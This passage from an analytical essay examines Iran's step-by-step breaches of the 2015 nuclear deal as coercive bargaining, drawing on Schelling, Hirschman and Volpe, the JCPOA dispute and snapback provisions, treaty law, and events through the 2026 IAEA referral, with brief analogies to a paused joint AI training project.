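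*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* supports part of this reasoning. It argues that compellent threats are more likely to work when the challenger can carry them out with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are very poor tools for compellence. An extra 2.2 kg of reactor-grade uranium is an almost trivial threat compared with a bomb, but Iran could carry out that threat, and then the next one, without much harm to itself.

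Promises can also be divided, and Schelling noted that two parties who do not trust each other may still manage an exchange if they make it in small instalments, because neither risks much at any one time. Iran offered to resume its commitments by "the same amount" as the other parties met its demands, which seems to have left room for such an exchange.

Schelling also wrote that an ideal compellent action would do little harm if the target complied promptly, do great harm if it did not, and stop automatically on compliance. A growing uranium stockpile comes close to meeting the first two conditions, since the small excess of August 2019 did not matter much but the stock of November 2020 did. It does not meet the third. If the other parties complied, for example by having a European bank handle an Iranian payment, Iran would still have to stop the centrifuges itself, and the other parties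 had to rely on its promise to do so.

None of this helps if the target cannot comply. Schelling wrote that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or cannot control himself. The Europeans understood Iran's demand, but they had little control over whether their companies would risk American penalties to buy Iranian oil. Iran could hope that the Europeans would press Washington in turn, but the tactic then depended on the Europeans persuading Washington, and Iran had no part in that.

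### Partial exit

The work of another economist, Albert Hirschman, helps explain Iran's decision to stay in the deal while breaking it. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) considers what people can do when an organisation they belong to, or a firm they buy from, gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Voice is more effective when the organisation fears that the complainer might leave. But someone who has left can no longer use that threat and usually has no further say.

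Hirschman treated the boycott as a mixture of exit and voice. People who boycott a firm stop buying from it to change its policy, and they promise to return when the policy changes. Graduated noncompliance is much like a boycott of selected rules. Iran stopped complying with part of the agreement, said why, and promised to resume. It also kept its seat on the Joint Commission, where it could keep arguing its case.

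According to Brewer and Tabatabai, Iran had several reasons not to leave the deal entirely. Leaving would have meant giving up the diplomatic high ground, and Iran probably preferred that the Europeans take the blame if the deal collapsed. By staying in, it could still benefit when the UN arms embargo expired in October 2020 and wait to see whether Trump would win another term. Leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, would have been riskier still. Other states would have suspected Iran of building a bomb and might have attacked before it had one.

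A state also cannot threaten to leave an agreement it has already left. If it keeps threatening to leave but never does, others will stop believing it. Leaving in steps lets it carry out part of the threat and still threaten to go further.

### Why each step must hurt and leave more to come

The target's choice can be put as a simple inequality. This is a sketch of the reasoning above and not a formula from Schelling's or Hirschman's work. The target has reason to concede if:

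cost of conceding < q × (R + p × F)

R is the harm that would end if the state reversed the steps it has already taken. F is the harm from the steps it could still take, and p is the probability that it will take them if the target refuses. q is the probability that the state will keep its promise to reverse its steps and take no more. If it breaks the promise, the target is assumed to suffer the same harm as if it had refused, in addition to the loss from making the concession.

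A step that does no harm adds nothing to R, but it can be useful early on because it raises p. This is the best argument for Iran's tiny first breach, which hardly affected breakout time but showed that Iran would act when it said it would. A state cannot rely on harmless steps for long, because a target that finds it can tolerate every step has little reason to fear another of the same size.

A state also should not do all the harm it can at the start. R would then be large, but F would be close to zero, and the target would have almost nothing left to prevent. Brewer and Tabatabai made this point about the United States, which had little left to deter Iran's next steps because it had already imposed its most powerful sanctions, on oil and banking. Iran still had "more chips it can play". A very large first step may also lower q, because the target may conclude that the state wanted the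 forbidden activity for its own sake.

A state can take only so many steps, because an agreement has only so many limits, and the steps that remain tend to be the dangerous ones. When Brewer and Tabatabai wrote in December 2019, Iran had taken four steps. At one step every 60 days, it would have six more opportunities before the US presidential election of November 2020. They saw four kinds of action it might take: shortening its breakout time much faster, for example by enriching to 20%; reducing inspectors' access; dropping the deal's restrictions on work related to weapons; or leaving the deal or the NPT altogether. All of these were more likely than the earlier steps to bring sanctions or an attack on Iran. A state can make its remaining steps last longer by dividing them further or waiting longer between them, but either weakens the pressure at any given time.

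When the steps run out, F falls to zero and the target only has to weigh R. R alone may still be a good deal. A stockpile keeps growing without any new announcement, so R can rise even when the state has no limits left to abandon. But R includes only what the state can undo, so it excludes what Iran's engineers had already learned from testing centrifuges. The target may also adapt to the harm over time, by preparing a military option or getting used to the new situation.

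### How much capability a state needs

In the inequality, a state wants both p and q to be high. Volpe argues that when a state bargains with its nuclear programme, one tends to fall as the other rises. His argument is about nuclear latency, which means being able to build a nuclear weapon but not having built one. A state that uses its latency for compellence moves towards a weapon, or threatens to, until another state meets its demand. The target is usually a great power, because even a few nuclear weapons in a weaker state's hands would limit how a great power could use its conventional forces. Great powers also often prefer to bargain before they resort to a preventive attack, so the weaker state has someone to bargain with.

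The threat is not believable if the state has too little latency. A state that cannot yet produce fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, may need many years to learn how, which gives other states time to stop it. Volpe gives the example of South Korea, which in 1975 had contracts with France for a reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. The United States threatened to reconsider its entire security relationship with South Korea, which then cancelled the contract for the plant.

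When a state has too much latency, its threat to build a bomb is credible, but its promise not to build one is hard to believe. A state that could produce a bomb's worth of material within weeks might do so before anyone could react, so the target will ask for deep cuts and strong guarantees. To provide them, the state can accept limits that lengthen its breakout time and inspections that would catch a violation early. It can build its plants above ground, where an enemy could bomb them, or depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. It can also take its reward in a form that others can withdraw, such as regular deliveries of fuel. Each of these is harder to accept when the programme is advanced, because the state has more to give up. By then the programme has usually also gained supporters at home, such as officials and scientists with a stake in keeping the large plants they run,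 and leaders may find it harder to overrule them.

Volpe finds a "sweet spot" between these extremes. A state enters it when it has all the pieces it needs to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, typically with a pilot plant operating and a larger one under construction. The state leaves the sweet spot when it starts to produce fissile material on a large scale. In an NPS Foundation interview (*Tristan Volpe, PhD*), he compares the relation between latency and bargaining leverage to an upside-down U.

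Some invented numbers show how the curve arises. Let F be 10 and R be zero, meaning the state has only threatened to act. With low latency, p might be 0.1 and q 0.9, so the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.9. With moderate latency, p might be 0.5 and q 0.7, which gives 3.5. With high latency, p might be 0.9 and q 0.2, which gives 1.8. If the target loses 3 by conceding, only the state with moderate latency will get the concession.

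The book tests this on four countries, each of which tried more than once.

| Country | Failed | Partly succeeded | Succeeded | Main demand in the successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1957–1960 | – | 1964–1970 | Return of Okinawa from US control |
| West Germany | 1961–1963 | 1963–1966 | 1966–1969 | Concessions from the Soviet Union and the United States in return for signing the NPT |
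| North Korea | 2002–2008 | – | 1991–1994 | Economic and political concessions, including energy aid |
| Iran | 2009–2010 | 2003–2005 | 2013–2015 | Relief from sanctions and changes in US policy |

Japan and West Germany fit the theory well. Both gained little from their threats while their civilian programmes were young, and more once they were close to being able to produce fissile material. Both also made their threats discreetly. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, linked the return of Okinawa to Japan's nuclear future in private talks, to avoid damaging the alliance. Later on, Japan's promise not to build a bomb was also easy to believe, because foreign suppliers could have punished its large nuclear power industry if it had built one.

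North Korea's case shows how bargaining leverage can fall once a nuclear programme becomes too advanced. North Korea had a large plant for separating plutonium by 1991, and in 1994 it reached an agreement with the United States that provided energy supplies it badly needed. By 2007 its programme was much more advanced, and it was reluctant to disable what it had built. In Volpe's assessment, it had moved beyond bargaining to a nuclear deterrent by the end of that year.

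Iran fits the theory less well. According to the same work, from 2009 it could quickly produce enough uranium for a bomb, and the United States repeatedly demanded an extensive rollback for that reason. The theory predicts failure from then on. Iran did fail in 2009–2010, but it succeeded in 2013–2015. Volpe argues that a state with an advanced programme can still win concessions if it gives up a lot at the outset for modest rewards. This is consistent with the deep cuts Iran made before it received any sanctions relief in January 2016. It also means that a state outside the sweet spot can still succeed, so the theory is better at predicting how much a state must give up for a deal than at ruling a deal out.

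Volpe lists 19 attempts by states to use their nuclear programmes as leverage between 1956 and 2015, of which six succeeded, two partly succeeded and 11 failed. Few of these were graduated noncompliance, because most of the early challengers hinted about lawful civilian programmes and had no limits to break. The list also ends before Iran's steps of 2019, but the reasoning about threats and promises still applies to them. A state that breaks limits one by one becomes more capable with each step, and at some point its promise to stop may lose more credibility than its threat gains.

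### Evidence that latency invites pressure

The political scientists Mehta and Whitlark are more pessimistic, and their results suggest that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes to see whether states with enrichment or reprocessing plants fare better in disputes. They expected that after the 2015 deal, latency would be more likely to harm Iran's economy and security than to help them.

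Their finding does not directly contradict Volpe's. Mehta and Whitlark looked at what happens to states that have latency, whether or not they use it to demand anything, while Volpe looked only at states that made a demand and asked when they got what they wanted. Latency could bring a state sanctions and threats in most years and a valuable concession in one of them. Volpe also accepts that a state can lose more in extracting a concession than the concession is worth.

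The disagreement still matters to a state considering graduated noncompliance, because the target can punish the state instead of conceding or tolerating the breach, and the inequality above leaves out that choice. If Mehta and Whitlark are right, many targets will prefer to punish. A small first step may then bring a larger penalty than the concession was worth, and the state will have to decide whether to take the next step under worse conditions. Volpe suggests conditions under which the target might bargain, but the 11 failures show that those conditions are hard to meet.

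### Restoring a bargain and revising one

A state can use these methods to demand restoration, where others return to a bargain they have broken, or revision, where others change terms they are still keeping. Iran demanded the restoration of the sanctions relief it had lost.

When a state demands that an agreement be restored, the parties have already settled in writing what each owes, so the target can expect the pressure to stop once it has delivered its part. The target also has some reason to believe the state's promise to stop, because the state was content with the same bargain before and kept it.

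A state that demands revision has no such text to point to and has to persuade the others that its new terms are the last it will ask for. Volpe cites work by Todd Sechser, which found that weaker states often resist powerful states' demands because they expect a concession to lead to more demands. Members of an agreement may fear further demands even from an equal, and they may fear that other members will copy the tactic. They can also refuse the new terms without breaking a promise of their own.

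The offer to reverse a step also changes when a state breaks a limit in order to have it raised. Iran offered to return to the old limits if the others restored sanctions relief. A state that wants a higher limit has nothing to reverse if the others agree to it, because its breach has become lawful. It can only offer to stop at the new limit, or to return to the old one in exchange for something less than a higher limit, such as a review or a vote.

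Revision does make threats easier to believe. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* finds that compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute. Iran could not seize its oil revenue by enriching uranium, but a state that wants permission to do something forbidden can simply start doing it. The other parties may doubt that it would ever stop, however, since each step already gives it part of what it wants. A member that resumed restricted AI training to end a pause would face this doubt from its first training run.

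## Whether Iran had a right to stop complying in part

Iran said the nuclear deal allowed its steps as a remedy for the return of US sanctions, and never accepted that they were a breach. Foreign Minister Zarif made this case in a January 2020 letter, which Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) attached to a new letter to the UN in August 2025. The E3 rejected the claim throughout. Whether Iran was right depends mainly on paragraphs 26, 36 and 37 of the deal, which appears as an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*.

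### Iran's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Paragraph 26 treats the return of US sanctions as grounds for Iran to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".
2. Paragraph 36 gives any party the same remedy if it has complained of another's serious failure to perform and the complaint remains unresolved.
3. The United States had re-imposed all the sanctions it had lifted, and the Europeans had not made up for the loss.
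4. Iran had referred the matter to the Joint Commission in May 2018 and then waited a year.

Iran concluded that from May 2019 it could stop performing some of its commitments without violating the agreement.

Nobody disputed that the sanctions had returned, but paragraph 26 supports Iran less strongly than Iran's letters suggest. In that paragraph, the US administration committed not to re-impose the sanctions. But the sentence about Iran's response says that "Iran has stated that it will treat" such a step as grounds to stop performing its commitments. This records Iran's position, and the other parties did not say that they agreed with it. The letter of August 2025 omits the opening words "Iran has stated that it" from its quotation, which makes a recorded statement look like an agreed rule. Still, the other parties accepted a text containing this warning, so they could hardly claim surprise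 when Iran acted on it.

Paragraph 36 gives a clearer right, but the complaining party must first take its complaint through a procedure. The party can then judge for itself whether the matter is resolved and whether the failure counts as "significant non-performance".

### The dispute procedure and snapback

| Stage | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Officials of the participating states try to resolve the complaint | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
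| Foreign ministers (optional) | Any participant may refer the complaint to them | 15 days, or longer if all agree |
| Advisory Board (optional) | One member from each side and one independent member give a non-binding opinion, alongside the ministers' review or in place of it | 15 days |
| Joint Commission again | It considers the board's opinion | 5 days at most |
| Complaining party | It may stop performing its commitments in whole or in part, notify the Security Council, or both | None |
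| Security Council | It votes on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted | 30 days from the notification |

Without extensions, a complaint could go from the first referral to the return of UN sanctions in 65 days.

The last stage is snapback. Normally, the Security Council can impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. Under that rule, Russia or China could have protected Iran. Under snapback, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto by any permanent member brings the sanctions back. Iran's friends cannot prevent the vote by declining to propose a resolution, because the Council's president must propose one if no member has done so within ten days. If the Council has not adopted the resolution after 30 days, all the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again. The complaining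 state can stop the process during those 30 days by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

Curtis and Lincy (2020), in *The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism*, point out that US and European negotiators designed the procedure to deal with violations by Iran. It was of little use to Iran, because a complaint about American sanctions would have ended with a vote on whether to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Iran's only usable remedy was to stop performing its own commitments.

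### Whether Iran had used the procedure

On 14 January 2020 the E3 replied in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020). They said that Iran "has never triggered" the dispute procedure and had no legal grounds to stop implementing the deal. Curtis and Lincy thought the deal's text appeared to support the E3, because a party must go through the formal process before it stops complying.

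Iran says it did go through the dispute process. According to Zarif's letter, Iran invoked paragraph 36 on 10 May 2018, two days after the US withdrawal. The Joint Commission met 15 days later, on 25 May, and the foreign ministers met on 6 July and again in September. Iran wrote again in August and November 2018 and in April 2019. In the November letter, it said it was holding off on the remedy to give the other parties time to keep their promises. Zarif adds that the E3 did not officially object until 21 June 2019, six weeks after Iran's first step.

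If these dates are right, Iran met the time limits easily. Paragraph 36 prescribes no form for a complaint, and Iran did not need to ask for an Advisory Board. The E3 can still argue that the 2018 meetings were ordinary consultations about the American withdrawal. The official statements that Zarif quotes are consistent with this argument, since they mention Iran's request and "unresolved issues" but not paragraph 36.

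By 2025 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) argued that Iran had first activated the procedure in July 2020 and that no participant had recognised any earlier attempt. Iran replied that paragraph 36 does not require recognition, and that if it did, the E3's own referral would fail too. The paragraph's wording seems to support Iran. The July 2020 complaint does not settle whether Iran had already activated the procedure. Crowell's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, describes it as a complaint about the E3, whereas the May 2018 complaint arose from the American withdrawal.

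A more serious difficulty for Iran was that the United States, which had done it the most harm, had left the agreement. In September 2020, when the E3 rejected an American attempt to use snapback, they declared in a statement published by the UK government that the United States had ceased to be a participant on 8 May 2018. The same reasoning weakens Iran's complaint, which came two days after that date, because the Joint Commission could not resolve a complaint against a government that no longer took part.

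Iran therefore also accused the Europeans of failing to perform. They answered that they had lifted every sanction the deal required them to lift and had also worked to support trade. Iran pointed out that in July 2018 the Joint Commission had called the "economic dividends" of sanctions relief an essential part of the deal, and that the remaining parties had then made 11 further commitments. The agreement also commits the parties to "agree on steps to ensure Iran's access" to trade and finance. But a promise to agree on steps is much vaguer than a promise to buy oil, and the EU had kept its specific promise not to re-impose its own sanctions. Iran's complaint against the Europeans, who were still in the procedure, was therefore weaker than its strong complaint against the United States, which was outside it.

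Iran could avoid this difficulty if paragraph 26 gave it a right that did not depend on the procedure. Zarif (2020), in *Dr. Zarif Letter to UN Secretary General*, claimed that it did, and that Iran could have acted immediately in May 2018 but chose to wait. The E3's statement of January 2020 did not discuss paragraph 26. The paragraph is probably Iran's best legal argument, but the argument depends on treating Iran's recorded warning as a right that the others had granted. The agreement gave no court or arbitrator the power to decide the question.

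Russia and China were more sympathetic to Iran. The Russian foreign ministry called Iran's steps "of a retaliatory nature" and blamed American violations in its response to the E3, which Iran Watch republished as *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020). The ministry argued that the drafters had created the dispute procedure for entirely different purposes, because nobody had foreseen that the United States would leave. China had called US policy "the root cause of the current crisis" in November 2019, according to Erästö, and now urged the parties to settle their differences within the Joint Commission.

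Calling the steps retaliation explains why Iran took them, but does not show that the agreement allowed them. The Russian comment contained the broader claim that Iran "fully complies with the JCPOA", which is hard to reconcile with what the inspectors had measured. It contained no claim that Iran had completed the procedure under paragraph 36.

### The referral of January 2020

The E3 had threatened to use the procedure in November 2019 and warned Iran again at a Joint Commission meeting on 6 December. They referred Iran's breaches to the commission on 14 January 2020, nine days after Iran announced that it no longer accepted any operational limits. The US Institute of Peace considered this the strongest action Europe had yet taken to enforce the deal. In their statement announcing the referral, the E3 said they were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure" and wanted to preserve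 the agreement.

Ten days later, the first time limit was about to run out. Borrell (2020), who coordinated the Joint Commission as the EU's foreign policy chief, announced in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* that the parties needed more time because the issues were complex. On 4 February he reportedly said that he would "continuously postpone" the deadline to keep the deal alive.

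Extensions required consensus, and under rules published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, each participant in the commission had one vote. Iran had good reason to agree, since refusing could have sent the dispute towards the Security Council. But it stated for the record that joining the consultations did not mean accepting the referral. Any one of the three European states could also have ended the delay by insisting on the next stage. By late February 2020 none had done so, and the foreign ministers had not met to discuss the dispute.

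### A penalty too large for small breaches

The E3 held back because their strongest penalty would probably have ended the agreement they wanted to save. Snapback restores all the provisions of the six old resolutions at once, so the E3 could not use it to bring back only some of the UN sanctions in response to a small excess of uranium. They also could not control the outcome once they had sent the dispute to the Security Council, because the United States, as a permanent member, could veto the continuation of sanctions relief. Iran had warned in the agreement about renewed sanctions, including through snapback, and Araghchi repeated the warning in January 2020. In Tasnim's *Iran’s 5th Step Keeps Balance in JCPOA, Diplomat Says* (2020), he said that talk of snapback would only hasten the end of the deal.

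Suppose, for illustration, that the deal is worth 100 to the E3 and a small Iranian breach reduces this to 95. If they tolerate the breach, they keep 95, but if they punish it with snapback and the deal collapses, they keep nothing. After a second breach the choice is between 90 and nothing, so tolerating it is still better. They should punish only if they expect Iran to go on until little of the deal is left, or if they think the penalty would make Iran return to the limits. Iran could exploit this as long as each step was small and the rest of the agreement remained valuable.

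On paper, the E3 had a smaller penalty available. Paragraph 36 allowed them, like Iran, to stop performing "in part", so the EU could have restored some of its own sanctions. Curtis and Lincy thought that a return of EU sanctions would probably signal the end of the agreement too. Restoring them might also have achieved little, because American sanctions had already driven many European companies out of Iran, leaving Iran with less European business to lose.

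The threat of snapback may still have discouraged larger breaches. Curtis and Lincy expected the E3 to keep extending the talks as long as Iran took no further steps. They thought the E3 might stop if Iran cooperated less with inspectors or enriched more uranium at Fordow. Iran kept its enrichment level at 4.5% for the rest of 2020. But the referral cannot have caused Iran's promise to announce no more steps, because Araghchi made it on 7 January, a week before the referral. At most, the E3's earlier warnings contributed to it.

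### Treaty suspension and countermeasures

Iran might also appeal to the general law on broken agreements. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to a treaty's purpose. A state specially affected by such a breach may suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, between itself and the state in breach. If the breach radically changes every party's position, any party except the one in breach may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as an example of this second case, because one state's rearmament threatens all the others.

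The rules on countermeasures apply more widely. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that international law permits in response to another state's unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may take countermeasures only to make the offending state comply with its obligations, and must stop once that state complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The state taking them must normally give notice and offer to negotiate first, and it remains bound by any dispute procedure between the two states.

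Iran's account of its steps closely follows the legal conditions for countermeasures. In its letter of August 2025, Iran calls the steps "gradual and proportionate" and mentions notice, reversibility and continued negotiation. It also says it meant to preserve the deal "by compelling compliance", which is the purpose of a countermeasure but also describes compellence. The small uranium excess of July 2019 fits the conditions well. The centrifuge research fits less well because engineers cannot unlearn its results, though the law requires reversibility only as far as possible. Proportionality is harder to judge because there is no obvious way to weigh lost oil sales against kilograms of uranium.

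Both bodies of law concern legal obligations, however, and the JCPOA may not have created any. *International Law Implications of the JCPOA* reports that commentators disagree about whether the agreement is a treaty. Arms Control Law's *The United States' "Withdrawal" from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) argues that it contains only political commitments. If so, Iran needed no legal excuse for exceeding the limits, but it also could not call the American withdrawal a breach of a treaty. To claim that the United States had acted illegally, Iran would have to identify another legal rule that it had broken.

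Iran therefore relied heavily on Resolution 2231. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, but the parts about implementing the deal use softer verbs. The Council "endorses" the JCPOA, "urges" its full implementation and "calls upon" all states to support it and not to undermine it. Opinio Juris' *The International Community and the Challenge to the Rule of Law* (2018) argues that these provisions commit every UN member, including the United States. It relies on the International Court of Justice, which has held that one must examine a resolution's language and circumstances before deciding whether it binds. Arms Control Law (2016) argues instead that the resolution did not make the JCPOA legally binding on the parties.

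The resolution's wording gives some support to the view that the deal remained non-binding. In paragraph 7 the Council decides that states "shall comply" with certain restrictions and "are called upon to comply" with others. The drafters would have had little reason to use two expressions in one sentence if both meant the same thing. The snapback provisions, by contrast, begin with "Decides", so they are binding whether or not the deal itself is.

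A binding resolution would not clearly have helped Iran either. If the Council's call to refrain from undermining the deal bound the United States, it also bound Iran. Iran would then have needed to show that its steps were part of implementing the agreement, which depends on the disputed meaning of paragraphs 26 and 36.

Countermeasures must also be directed at the state that broke the law. Iran could not exceed its enrichment limit towards the United States while observing it towards Germany, so its steps affected every other party, including Russia and China, which Iran did not accuse of re-imposing sanctions. The rule in Article 60 for breaches that change every party's position fits Iran's situation better, but it applies only if the JCPOA is a treaty.

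### What legal cover adds

A defensible legal claim helped Iran even though the E3 rejected it. Iran could present each step as something the agreement allowed, which made its promise to stay in it more believable. Russia and China could describe the steps as a response to American conduct and criticise the E3 for escalating. Iran could also use the claim to dispute any penalty. In 2025 it argued that its steps were a lawful remedy for earlier violations and so could not justify snapback, but the E3 used snapback that year anyway.

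The claim also put some limits on Iran, because a state that says it is only enforcing an agreement has to accept the agreement's terms and end its enforcement measures when the other parties comply. Zarif held the Europeans to the same standard. When they called for a new long-term framework for Iran's nuclear programme, he accused them of reopening settled terms and described their attitude as "what’s mine is mine and what’s yours is negotiable".

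A state that only wants the terms changed could not make Iran's claim. Paragraphs 26 and 36, Article 60 and the rules on countermeasures all require another party to have failed to meet its obligations. That condition is not met if all the members are following a rule that one of them now thinks is mistaken. The Security Council also decided in Resolution 2231 that the JCPOA's provisions should not set precedents for other states or for principles of international law, so another government could not cite paragraph 36 as a precedent.

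Such a state might argue instead that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the change affects an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do. International courts have been very reluctant to accept the argument. A member of a joint AI project would find it especially hard to use if the agreement had provided from the start for lifting the pause once the safety problem was solved, because the parties would have foreseen that change. The member could ask for the review the agreement provided, but it would have no legal ground for restarting the training before the others agreed.

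## What Iran gained and lost, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 Iran asked to sell its oil and to use the world's banks again. By the end of 2020 it had achieved neither, and in 2025 it was still asking the United States to lift sanctions. Iran's gains and losses in 2019 and 2020 have to be assessed separately from those of later years, because from January 2021 it went far beyond its earlier small breaches.

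### The response to the first five steps

Brewer and Tabatabai saw two ways to meet Iran's demands. The Europeans could find a way around the American sanctions, or the United States could return to the deal. Europe tried the first with its trading company INSTEX, which covered only goods that the United States did not sanction. The E3 declared INSTEX operational on 28 June 2019, but it completed no transaction that year, and they confirmed its first in March 2020.

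INSTEX, Europe's vehicle for trade with Iran, brought Iran little relief. In *How Iran Overplayed its Hand*, Smetana (2025) attributes this to American penalties. Using INSTEX did not protect companies from them, so a European manufacturer that sold far more in America than in Iran had little reason to try it.

By December 2019 the United States had increased its pressure with additional sanctions, and the Europeans had reportedly threatened to start the deal's dispute procedure, which they did the next month. Brewer and Tabatabai concluded that Iran's approach "hasn't succeeded" so far and had brought it more pressure. The American campaign had also damaged Iran's economy enough to help set off nationwide protests in November, and security forces killed hundreds of people while suppressing the protests. Iran's steps had done nothing to relieve the economic damage, though they did not cause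 it, since the oil and banking sanctions were already a year old.

Iran did gain some things it had not asked for. The new policy was popular within Iran's political system and gave President Rouhani a boost he needed after a year of waiting without results. Iran also resumed nuclear work that the deal had stopped and showed that it could respond to pressure by applying its own.

Iran also kept some European goodwill, although its steps used up part of it. The E3 refused to join the American campaign, did not press their own complaint of January 2020, and rejected Washington's attempt to use snapback that September. These decisions kept UN sanctions from returning for another five years. But Iran would have had at least as much European support if it had stayed within the limits.

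Iran also applied military pressure alongside the nuclear steps. In 2019 it targeted European, Japanese and Gulf Arab oil tankers and oil production in the region, according to Brewer and Tabatabai, who also mention a reported cruise missile strike on Saudi territory in September. They saw the military and nuclear measures as parts of one strategy. Iran was signaling that if it could not sell its oil, America's partners and allies would not be able to sell or ship theirs safely either. European governments were also trying to prevent a war in the Gulf, so it is hard to credit the nuclear steps alone for any European restraint in those months.

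### The larger steps from 2021

In December 2020, after the US presidential election, Iran enacted a law that ordered much larger breaches. It had two motives, according to The Iran Primer's *Part 4* (2021), which reproduces the Arms Control Association's fact sheet on Iran's breaches. Iran wanted to press the United States and the other parties to deliver sanctions relief, and it was responding to the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist. The law required Iran's atomic energy organisation to:

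- produce 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20% every year;
- install 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges within three months and 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by the end of 2021;
- open a plant for making uranium metal within five months;
- stop applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra inspection measures on 21 February 2021, unless Iran had received certain sanctions relief by then.

These amounts were no longer symbolic. A year's production of 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20% would contain about 24 kg of uranium-235, just under the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for one weapon. Enriching to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons-grade, compared with about 70% for 5%. The core of a uranium bomb is made of uranium metal, which the deal had banned Iran from producing for 15 years. By February 2021 Iran had reportedly made several grams of the metal from natural uranium in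 a laboratory. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran could quickly remove the equipment but would keep the knowledge it had gained.

Iran started enriching uranium to 20% at the underground Fordow plant on 4 January 2021, after notifying the IAEA. It used the 1,044 old centrifuges it had restarted there a year earlier. The restart had involved only a modest amount of enrichment, but it left the plant running and ready to enrich to more dangerous levels.

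Iran's stated reason for enriching uranium to 20% was also predictable. A research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes runs on fuel enriched to about that level. In December 2019 Brewer and Tabatabai warned that if Washington ended the sanctions waivers for importing this fuel, Iran would have political cover for making its own. The Trump administration let the waivers lapse, and Iran cited the reactor as its justification.

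This was still graduated noncompliance in form, because Iran announced the new breaches in advance, tied them to sanctions relief and remained in the deal. But the law set quotas and dates, which probably left the government less room to adjust than in July 2019, when Rouhani carried out one threat and shelved another, on the Arak reactor. Other governments had more reason to believe that Iran would take the next step, but they also had to wonder whether its negotiators could stop the programme in return for a partial concession.

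In 2021, Iran cut back inspections and began enriching uranium to 60%. It added to its stock of 60% uranium from 2022 through 2024.

| | November 2020 | June 2025, before the strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 4.5% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 2,442.9 kg, 12 times the deal's limit | About 9,040 kg, about 45 times the limit |
| Uranium-235 it contained | At most about 91 kg in the whole stock | About 265 kg in the 60% material alone |
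| Inspectors' record | Almost complete | Gaps in the record of centrifuges, rotors and other items |

Uranium enriched to 60% has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, so very little further enrichment is needed for a weapon. Smetana puts Iran's breakout time in mid-2025 at two or three days. Iran could have turned its 60% stock into enough weapons-grade uranium for about nine bombs in about three weeks at Fordow. It had produced almost a third of that stock in the preceding three months.

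Iran had the material for a bomb, but until mid-2024 US intelligence judged that it was not doing the key work needed to produce a testable nuclear device, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a June 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review. Still, other governments now had much less time to react if Iran decided to build a bomb.

### The talks and strikes of 2025

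The United States and Iran never agreed on how to restore the 2015 deal, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes. The parties could use snapback only until October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption, when many of its restrictions would also end. The E3 had signalled that they would use snapback unless Iran returned to compliance or there was a new agreement.

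Smetana argues that while Iran was negotiating with Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, it sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60% to put Washington under similar time pressure. Iran wanted American sanctions lifted and a guarantee that it could keep enriching to 3.67%. In return, according to Smetana, it was willing to ship its highly enriched uranium abroad, remove its extra centrifuges and accept intrusive inspections again. So six years after its first step, Iran was offering to return to roughly what it had accepted in 2015.

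According to Iran, Witkoff provisionally accepted low-level enrichment. Smetana finds support for this in various sources and writes that the administration then reversed its position under pressure from Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and American hardliners. It now demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, which Iran had never been willing to do.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in. The 12-day conflict included strikes on the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors had until then visited its facilities almost daily. Later that year the E3 used snapback, which restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended.

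### War and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. The most intense fighting wound down in April. That month the United States began to blockade Iran's ports, then lifted the blockade during talks in the summer and resumed it in July, according to Phillips (2026), in *Trump urges Israel to not strike Iran until new government formed*.

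The best-known figure for Iran's uranium predates both wars. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the strikes of June 2025 began. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not verify the location or condition of this material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It also could not locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. The agency therefore could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. It was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors had never visited, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

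On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such referral in 20 years, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The board accused Iran of failing to declare nuclear material and open it to inspection, as the NPT requires.

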